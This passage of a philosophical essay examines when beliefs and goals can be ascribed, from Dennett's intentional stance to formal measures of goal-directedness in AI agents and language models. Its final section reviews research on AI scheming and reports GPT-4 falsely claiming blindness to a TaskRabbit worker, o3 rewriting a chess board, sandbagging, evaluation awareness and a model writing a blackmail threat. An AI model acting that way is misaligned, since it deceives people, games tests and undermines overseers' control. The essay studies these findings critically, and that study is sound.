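This is an analogy, since nobody has written down a person's behaviour in bits and measured how much belief-talk shortens it. Dennett claims only to have shown that his view may well be right. His test also doesn't establish that intentional vocabulary is indispensable. Under that test, a pattern is real if its description is shorter than the full record, but another description might be shorter still. "The thermostat wants the room at 68 degrees" is much shorter than a record of every time the switch has opened and closed. Bennett's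 rule about the switch is also much shorter than that record, and it is more exact than the sentence about wanting. To show that we need to mention the want, one would have to compare the description that mentions it with the best rival description, not with the full record.

Two real patterns can also conflict. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones may count it as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she orders for dinner. Dennett says that if both predict her well overall, there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

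It would be surprising to conclude that about an intention to die, and Brown and Jones have only watched Ella. Two interpretations that predict equally well in ordinary circumstances may give different predictions when somebody intervenes. A habit and a desire for pellets both predict that a trained rat will press its lever, but if an experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat, only the habit predicts that it will keep pressing. Dennett could answer that two interpretations might predict equally well under every intervention. That may be so, but one would have to try the interventions before deciding that there was nothing more to find out.

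### What an all-knowing physicist would miss

Perhaps we use intentional vocabulary only because we know too little physics. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett thought that talk of belief and desire would be poorly justified if our ignorance were the best reason for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the difficulty with Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do, particle by particle, without supposing that anyone believes anything. If people are believers only because the intentional stance is needed to predict them, they would seem not to be believers from the Martians' point of view.

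Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order in countless other ways, or another broker could have placed it, with about the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed the pattern, much as someone who thinks only one make of spark plug could work doesn't understand the engine.

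The Martians could discover this without the intentional stance, however. Since they can calculate what will happen, they can also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand or sent a telegram. They would find that the market moved in the same way each time. But to say briefly what these cases had in common, they would need a term that covered every way of ordering 500 shares and nothing else. That term would not have to be about beliefs, since a simple automatic trading program can place the same order.

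Dennett gives a better example in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. A restaurant puts a sign in English in its window, offering a free lunch. The sign should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its lettering should matter less than changing its meaning. The people who come in share the belief that there is free food inside. A list of the light patterns that bring people in would be endless, and it would not explain why a shout from the doorway has the same effect.

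Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will brake at a crossroads five miles away and so avoid a collision.

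The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, puts us in the Martians' position. It is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly. Yet some arrangements of cells work as computers, so in principle one of them could play chess. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could guess its next move by looking for a good one, while anyone else would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess could be wrong if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and damage it. But the person guessing can explain why very different arrangements of cells would have led to the same move.

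These cases show that intentional vocabulary is dispensable for predicting events but not for explaining a pattern among them. An all-knowing physicist could predict any single event without it, so we need it for prediction only because of our own limits. But with the broker, the diners and the chess player, very different physical causes lead to the same result when they give the system the same information or serve the same end. This pattern is a fact about those systems, and a physicist who never grouped the causes together would not have explained it, even after predicting every event.

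Dennett adds that the Martian treats his human rival as someone who can make a bet and wants to win it, so the Martian is already using the intentional stance towards one person. Any being that communicates or argues about theories must think of itself this way. That makes intentional concepts unavoidable for the Martian, but it doesn't show that he needs them to predict anyone else.

### Lecterns and thermostats

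A lecturer could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. From this, the lecturer would correctly predict that the lectern won't move. If a correct prediction of this kind is enough to show that the lectern has beliefs, then everything has beliefs.

Dennett raises this objection himself. He answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and wants to match, so the intentional stance did not improve our predictions. The idea of a real pattern supports this answer, because adding the belief and the want to "It stays put" makes the description longer without making it more accurate.

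The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it responds to its surroundings. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. We don't need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, since we know how it works, but McCarthy thought such simple cases made it easier to see what an ascription means. He expected ascriptions to be most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely.

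Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he points out that they are about very little. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected differently. So at most it believes that something is too high or too low, and it has no concept of heat. Suppose that engineers give it a camera to spot people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the task of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to think of another job the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually, Dennett says, we can call its states beliefs about the heat in the particular room it heats.

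On this view, there is no exact point at which a device begins to have beliefs. This is reasonable, since it is hard to find such a point among animals either. But Dennett's criterion implies more about what is inside a system than it first seems to, because any device that copes with so many changes must have many internal states that affect one another.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligent behaviour, however varied, is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts in the same way and prints the next line. It would seem as intelligent as the people who had written the conversations, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up.

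Nobody could build this machine in practice. If a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine needs replies for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but a definition of intelligence should still classify the machine correctly.

This seems to succeed as an objection to a definition. If being a believer just means being predictable from the intentional stance, Dennett must call the machine a believer for as long as its stored conversations last. He could accept that, but it is easier to believe that whoever wrote the conversations did the thinking.

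The objection is much weaker against the practice of inferring beliefs from behaviour. Block's machine contains the equivalent of the full list of dots. Any real device that conversed as well would have to be enormously smaller, so it would have to exploit patterns in conversation instead of storing every line. Its size is therefore evidence of how it works. This evidence is weaker for any particular answer, because the device could have stored that answer whole, even if it could not have stored all of them. That is a reason to ask it questions that nobody is likely to have asked before.

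### As if it wanted something

An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes falls for a second-best one. He had worked out from this that he could protect Dennett's water pump by offering the lightning a better and more obvious path. The American philosopher John Searle would say that lightning only behaves as if it wanted something, and he thought the same of computers. As Allen reports, Searle argued that a program could converse well enough to pass for human without understanding anything. In his view, talk of the program's beliefs would at best be a metaphor borrowed from the minds of the people who use it, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right.

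Dennett argued in 1969 that what a computer's states are about depends on people. In 1987 he argued that human mental states also derive their meaning from something else, namely evolution. On this later view, we can't say what a human mental state is about without knowing what it is for, and evolution determines what it is for, because our bodies are survival machines for our genes.

This reply challenges Searle to explain why meaning that comes from evolution should be genuine when meaning that comes from programmers is not, but it doesn't show that a chess program understands chess. Searle's answer depends on a notion of understanding that Allen finds not entirely clear. Better predictions won't end the disagreement, because Searle grants that a machine could behave just as well without understanding. So his objection, if it is right, supports the falsity claim about computers but not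 the dispensability claim, since the electrician's metaphor may have saved the pump.

### The wasp and the cricket

A wasp called Sphex paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual telling, she will do this as many times as the experimenter moves the cricket, so the behaviour that looked prudent is a fixed routine.

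Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and notes that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. He found no experiment on it after 1985, and he argues that the results don't support the story's clear message. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times, and she checked her burrow every time. But he also found wasps in another colony that took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

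Anyone who predicted that the wasps would soon stop checking would have been wrong about the colony that never changed. The wasps in the other colony did change, so the routine is not always fixed. People who describe only the wasps that never changed make Sphex seem more like a machine than Fabre's observations justify.

### Beliefs in language models

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies such theories to "language agents", programs that combine a large language model with a memory and a way of acting. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues populated with agents built on 2023 models. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and records what it observes in plain English in a file. The language model picks out the important and relevant entries, draws general conclusions from them, and writes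 a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without ascribing this goal, we could hardly explain what united so many conversations or why the party gradually took shape. They consider several theories of belief and desire:

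- For a dispositionalist such as Robert Stalnaker, to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true. The agent seems to qualify.
- For an interpretationist such as Dennett, it is enough that the agent's behaviour makes sense as the rational pursuit of a party. Here too the agent seems to qualify.
- Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the agent can't have experiences, it is at most a borderline believer.

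Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief depends on experience. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that the aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

The agent is a favourable case for them because its designers wrote the goal into its description in English. That makes the goal easy to identify, but it doesn't show that the sentence works as a desire does. One could test this by deleting the sentence or changing the goal it states, and seeing whether the agent's plans changed to match. The language model might also be continuing a familiar story about someone who organises a party, rather than pursuing the goal. One could test for this by introducing an obstacle that such stories seldom include, and seeing whether the agent found a way round it.

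A language model in an ordinary conversation is harder to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is difficult to establish what current models believe and aim at, and that there may be no definite answer. A model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes. This is much like the disagreement between Brown and Jones, and Smith and colleagues propose trying to resolve it in a similar way, by varying the prompt and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

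David Chalmers suggested the term "quasi-belief" in 2025. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whatever else real belief may require. The term is useful because it lets people study what a model will say and do without first settling their dispute with Searle. But a particular ascription can still be inaccurate, and McCarthy's condition is a good way to check. When we say that a woman believes the last train leaves at ten, we expect her to answer a question about it correctly, leave dinner in time, and warn a friend who is running late. If a model gives the right time when asked but then plans an evening that ends at eleven, saying that it believes the last train leaves at ten tells us less than saying so of her.

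## Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credit a simulated townsperson with wanting to hold a party because, in their judgement, its behaviour would otherwise be hard to explain. Since 2018 several groups have tried to replace this kind of judgement with a calculation. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much ascribing a goal to a system helps predict its behaviour. The result depends on whether they compare predictions based on the goal with blind guesses or with predictions based on a mechanism. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper for mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

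### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A "device" hypothesis is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it.

They start by giving each kind a probability of one half. They divide the agents' half among the possible goals and the devices' half among the possible rules. Every hypothesis assigns some probability to the moves that the system then makes, and Bayes's rule gives

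P(agent | moves) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to those moves, and *B* is the same for the device hypotheses. Considering more goals or more rules has a price, because each then starts with a smaller share. With four equally likely goals, the right one starts with a quarter of the agents' half, which costs 2 bits.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves one square at a time through a simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. Their agents head for one of the balloons and make mistakes at some unknown rate. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is on the square ahead. That gives 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules for a device, or about 280 trillion, before allowing for random slips.

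The table shows how many bits it takes to record the triangle's moves using each kind of hypothesis. Fewer bits mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 moves | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 moves when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
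| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moved at random 100 times | 204 | 208 | Device |

The difference of about 10 bits in the second row means that an agent is more than 900 times as probable as a device. The third row shows that a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent.

The last row is misleading. Guessing at random among four moves takes 2 bits a move, or 200 bits for 100 moves, so both kinds of hypothesis did worse than guessing. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because the two probabilities have to add up to one even when neither kind of hypothesis fits.

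The results also depend on which agents one includes. The triangle that changed course counts as an agent only because the researchers let agents switch goals. If an agent has to keep the same goal, the triangle's moves take 133 bits and it counts as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that one might also say the triangle in the fourth row wants to avoid walls, but all four goals in the comparison were balloons, so the result shows only that the triangle wasn't trying to reach a balloon.

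The choice of devices matters even more. In theory one could include every rule that a computer can follow, and treat shorter programs as more probable. Some of those programs would work out the best route to a given goal, as an agent hypothesis does. The best device description would then be longer than the best agent description by at most the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues recognise this and suggest also penalising devices for slow computation. However, their agents incur no penalty for planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. These difficulties make sense if having a goal is one way for a mechanism to be organised. No method could then distinguish agents from all mechanisms, though this one can distinguish them from simple ones.

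### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave devices out and measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG (entropy is a measure of randomness). In slightly simplified notation,

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

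The symbols have these meanings:

- *U* is the goal, written as a score for each possible outcome.
- π is the system's actual behaviour, meaning how probable each action is in each situation.
- *s* is what the system can observe when it makes a decision, *d* is the action it takes, and *n* is the number of actions open to it.
- π′ is a model of something that pursues *U* with a certain degree of success. For each average score that is possible, the model is the behaviour that achieves this score while being as random as it can otherwise be.
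- Σ adds up the decisions, and E takes the average over what happens when the system behaves according to π.
- "max" means that one keeps whichever model predicts the system best.

The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the action, and the second measures how well blind guessing predicts it. Using the most random model avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its success rate.

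MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The score is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so its predictions earn on average

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits

Guessing scores log₂ ½ = −1 bit, so the mouse's MEG is −0.72 − (−1), or 0.28 bits per choice. The paper gives 0.19 because it uses natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 1 bit per choice.

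Suppose an observer had four possible goals in mind for the mouse. Naming the cheese then takes 2 bits, which count against the goal, as in Orseau and colleagues' comparison. Knowing the goal saves an average of only 1.4 bits in describing 5 choices, which is less than the 2 bits needed to name it, but 5.6 bits in describing 20. This calculation slightly favours the goal because it treats the 80% as known in advance, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates. Their method gives a saving of 3.4 bits for 16 successes in 20 choices, which still exceeds 2 bits. MEG subtracts nothing for naming a goal, even when one searches through many goals for the one that fits best.

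A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, the maximum. The formula allows models that pursue the worst outcome as reliably as others pursue the best, and one of these predicts the fleeing mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point this out in a footnote. They say it fits the idea that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that one could instead give below-chance behaviour a minus sign. Without the sign, a high score for cheese may mean that the mouse is avoiding it.

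The experiments used a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blew the traveller towards it. A program that always made the best move towards the goal square scored 37.8 for that goal. Widening the goal to four squares lowered the score to 18.9. More ways of behaving now did well, so doing well was weaker evidence of aiming at the goal.

In another experiment, the program usually made the best move but sometimes made a random one. When one move in ten was random, it scored only 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the best-fitting goal that a neural network found. The likely reason is that, in the models, imperfect goal-seekers make minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, whereas the program was as likely to move at random beside a cliff as anywhere else. Another goal therefore predicted the program's moves much better than its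 real goal did, so the goal with the highest MEG need not be the one the designers built in.

### Beating chance and beating a mechanism

MEG compares a goal only with guessing. Suppose the mouse always turns towards whichever nostril picks up the stronger smell. The goal of getting cheese predicts every choice and scores 1 bit each time, but so does this rule about nostrils, which describes the mechanism. Orseau and colleagues do compare goals with mechanisms, but only with the mechanisms they list, so a better one they left out could change the result.

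The MEG of Loeb's hungry caterpillars for food depends on where the experimenter puts the leaves. If the leaves are always at the bright end of the tube, caterpillars that crawl towards light get the maximum score. If the leaves are always at the dark end, the caterpillars get the maximum again, because they reliably go away from food. Their score falls to zero only if the experimenter puts the leaves at either end at random, regardless of where the light is. The caterpillars behave in the same way in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the conditions of measurement, and suggest that intervening in those conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. This would bring their measure closer to the tests that Heyes and Dickinson demanded for rats.

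### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its arguments are variations on the mouse example.

In one example, the maze has no cheese. All routes are then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence, but the formula gives the opposite result. If every route gets the same score, the only model left is random guessing, which predicts no better than chance, so MEG is zero. They concede this in a footnote, adding that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them shows any sign of being directed towards it.

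The example reveals a different weakness from the one they describe. A mouse that searches hard for cheese also scores zero if there is none, although it is clearly looking for something, like the person hunting for a pin in a room without pins. The obvious remedy is to watch the same mouse in mazes that contain cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score means a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

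In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every choice again has the same result, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the zero depends on how one sets up the problem. One could, for example, give a higher score for falling in sooner. But that would be a different goal, and a mouse that kept taking the quickest way in would provide evidence for it.

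Their objection about how finely one describes a goal is much better. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to stop another animal from having the cheese. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart. If the mouse only wants to stop being hungry, it should lose interest after eating its fill of something else. Swapping one piece for another should matter only if it wants that particular piece. But one can always think of two goals that differ only in situations nobody has tried. In the cliff experiment, for example, the program with four goal squares headed for the nearest ones, so a goal that included only those squares fitted its behaviour better than its actual goal.

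Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals that concern the world rather than the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score can't by itself identify a system's goal. Researchers have to propose goals first, and if they propose the wrong ones, they may get a high score or miss a goal altogether.

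Their last variation has two mice in the maze, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If each decision depends on the other, the diagram of causes contains a circle, which the method doesn't allow. Part of this difficulty comes from the example, since a mouse can't see a decision the other is making at the same moment. If each mouse responds to the other's last move, the causes run forward in time, and one can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings and calculate the first one's MEG as before. The calculation becomes hard when each mouse chooses its strategy by reasoning about the other's. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may then be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the known methods for solving such problems become exponentially slower as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical obstacle to measuring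 goals in large groups of agents, but it doesn't show that the agents have no goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model somebody has chosen for it. This is true of MEG, but once the model is chosen, the fit doesn't depend on the observer. Any two people who choose the same goal, options and maze will get 0.28 bits for the same mouse. Orseau and colleagues' result is more subjective, as they say, because it depends on how probable one thought each hypothesis beforehand. The influence of these starting probabilities shrinks, however, as the system makes more moves.

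Rajcic and Søgaard would observe agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, instead of measuring goals. Simulations would be useful, but an observer who records that an agent persisted still has to describe what it persisted in trying to do.

### Looking for the goal inside

Perhaps researchers could find goals inside the system instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Those who try this with neural networks usually train a probe, a small separate program that learns to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity.

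Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained copies of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learnt from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from one token chosen at random. Xu and Rivera regard the sparser training as similar to working for a rare reward, which should favour systems that plan ahead. Their probe learnt to tell the two kinds of copy apart, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten random tokens from each text in between. The probe had evidently found a trace of how the models were trained. But Xu and Rivera did not show that the sparsely trained copies were pursuing anything, so the trace counts as goal-directedness only by analogy.

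Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such probe can work, since very different internal states might serve the same goal. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the networks' raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a probe. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learnt. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly.

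This inference is too strong. A network's weights completely determine how it sorts, so any difference in how two networks sort must be present in their weights. One could probably tell which task a network had learnt just by giving it some examples to sort. The experiment shows that the information about the task was in a form these probes couldn't read. It is also debatable whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

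In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Turning or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

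A key that opened nothing did affect the model's behaviour. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt from games that keys lead to progress. An observer who watched only those moves might conclude that the model wanted the key.

The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and even on the largest grids it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were the best moves on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the mistakes came from a false picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

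If that is right, the model can be wrong and act accordingly, which is one requirement for having beliefs. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a mistake would fit a map with random errors. In a maze with few walls, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a mistake could easily look correct on the wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did. The reconstructed map did better only when the researchers allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, which makes any move more likely to count as correct.

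It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe decodes. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probe had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processed the maze or just before it produced its answer. The probe may therefore have been decoding a copy of information that affects the moves by some other path.

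### Able but not willing

If a system reaches its goal only some of the time, it may be unable to do better or it may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as how fully a system uses its abilities to reach a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

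Two mice might each reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a perfect nose and could always have reached it, so it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The other has a poor nose that is right only 80% of the time, so it could not have done better and scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. A third mouse, with a perfect nose, that always fled from the cheese would score −1. MEG gives the first two mice the same 0.28 bits if we treat the cheese's position as what they observe, and it gives the third the maximum.

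Applying the definition requires knowing what a system can do. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks and tested the steps separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would average several. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in this test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well in the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts 17, and the model actually reaches 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

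They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

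The researchers also found that adding an instruction to "really go for it" improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, while adding one that said its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured abilities allowed.

Calling the models "unwilling" is an interpretation of these results. A model might do worse on the larger task because it can't combine steps it can do separately. To check, Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together. They also found that longer conversations did not explain the decline. The best explanation is that the models stopped measuring too early, though they could have continued.

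A low score does not show that a model lacked a goal, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how well each model pursued the goal in its instructions. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and to finish promptly. A model trained this way might stop after one measurement, and so score low on building towers, because it was pursuing brevity.

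## What tests on language models show about drives and intentions

Calling a model "unwilling" may seem to explain more than it does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a similar warning about artificial intelligence researchers who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then came to believe that it understood something or had a goal. In a passage that *Wishful Mnemonics* (2023) takes from the researcher Melanie Mitchell, he says that such a person is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all himself. He advised calling the code G0034 instead and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it did part of the work of understanding. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, these "wishful mnemonics" were one of three mistakes that McDermott's paper concentrated on.

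Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers without labelling them, so no programmer names a piece of its code GOAL. The mental words come in later, when researchers describe what a model did. They also appear in the model's own output, because it learnt to write from people who describe themselves as wanting and fearing things. McDermott's advice still works here. If someone explains a model's behaviour by a survival drive, we can call the drive G0034 and ask what a model with G0034 would do that other models wouldn't. A more informative name is justified if a researcher can answer that question and then sees the model behave that way.

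### From ape language to AI scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on "scheming" by AI systems is repeating the mistakes of people who tried to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the system.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learnt 132 signs in the first few years, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She might have been making a new phrase, as admirers believed, or two separate signs, one for the water and one for the bird. Nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

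Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs. After hours of watching the videos, he realised that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, as Clever Hans's questioners had prompted the horse. In his best-known "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim just asked repeatedly for an orange. Terrace asked whether the apes had simply learnt that they got a treat sooner if they made plenty of signs. After he published his results, funding for such research collapsed.

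Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that much of the evidence for scheming is just as anecdotal. In a famous case, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

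They also complain that many studies lack a hypothesis and a proper control. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. We would expect the same result if models just tend to follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might equally have been playing badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.)

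Another complaint is that nobody has said clearly what would count as evidence of scheming. Researchers often give a model one goal, let it discover a reason to pursue another, and report that it sometimes switches. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that a different dessert is better. If the model wavered between them, they say, the result would have the same form as many findings about scheming, but nobody would be alarmed.

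The dessert example suggests a good control experiment, but it doesn't show that the alarming results are meaningless. If models waver about desserts as often as about being shut down, shutdown has no special effect on them, but if they resist shutdown more often than they change desserts, that difference needs an explanation. Even if the cause is the same, a model that might not let people turn it off is a bigger practical problem than one that can't choose a dessert.

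Summerfield and colleagues also object to mental language that the results don't support, and recommend a principle of parsimony much like Morgan's canon. For example, one group reported that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. But a network that can tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields doesn't necessarily know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection seems fair. To show that a model knows about its own situation, researchers would at least have to show that it behaves differently when its own conversation contains signs of a test.

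### What the critics' opponents said

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of this in a published reply. The researcher agreed that measuring how often models misbehave requires good controls, because a model will do almost anything if told to. But a single example can be enough to show that a model is capable of something, provided the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. And if a developer claims that its model always keeps to certain rules, one violation refutes the claim. The researcher classed a well-known blackmail study as evidence of this last kind. In it, a model playing an office assistant threatened to reveal an employee's affair. Summerfield and colleagues say the study's team admitted in supplementary material that they had closed off other ways of reaching the goal, while the researcher says the team had stated prominently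 that it was a stress test.

The reply is right that different aims need different evidence. However, a single violation is very little evidence about motives. It shows that the model will sometimes write a threat, but not what the threat was for.

The two sides disagree more sharply about mental language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how the actor will behave at home. According to the reply, if a model plays characters who have beliefs and desires, then mental words are the right words for those characters, and the character most users meet is the assistant that the developers trained. A second commentator adds that strategic deception can't be defined without mental words, since it means trying to make somebody believe something that one doesn't believe oneself.

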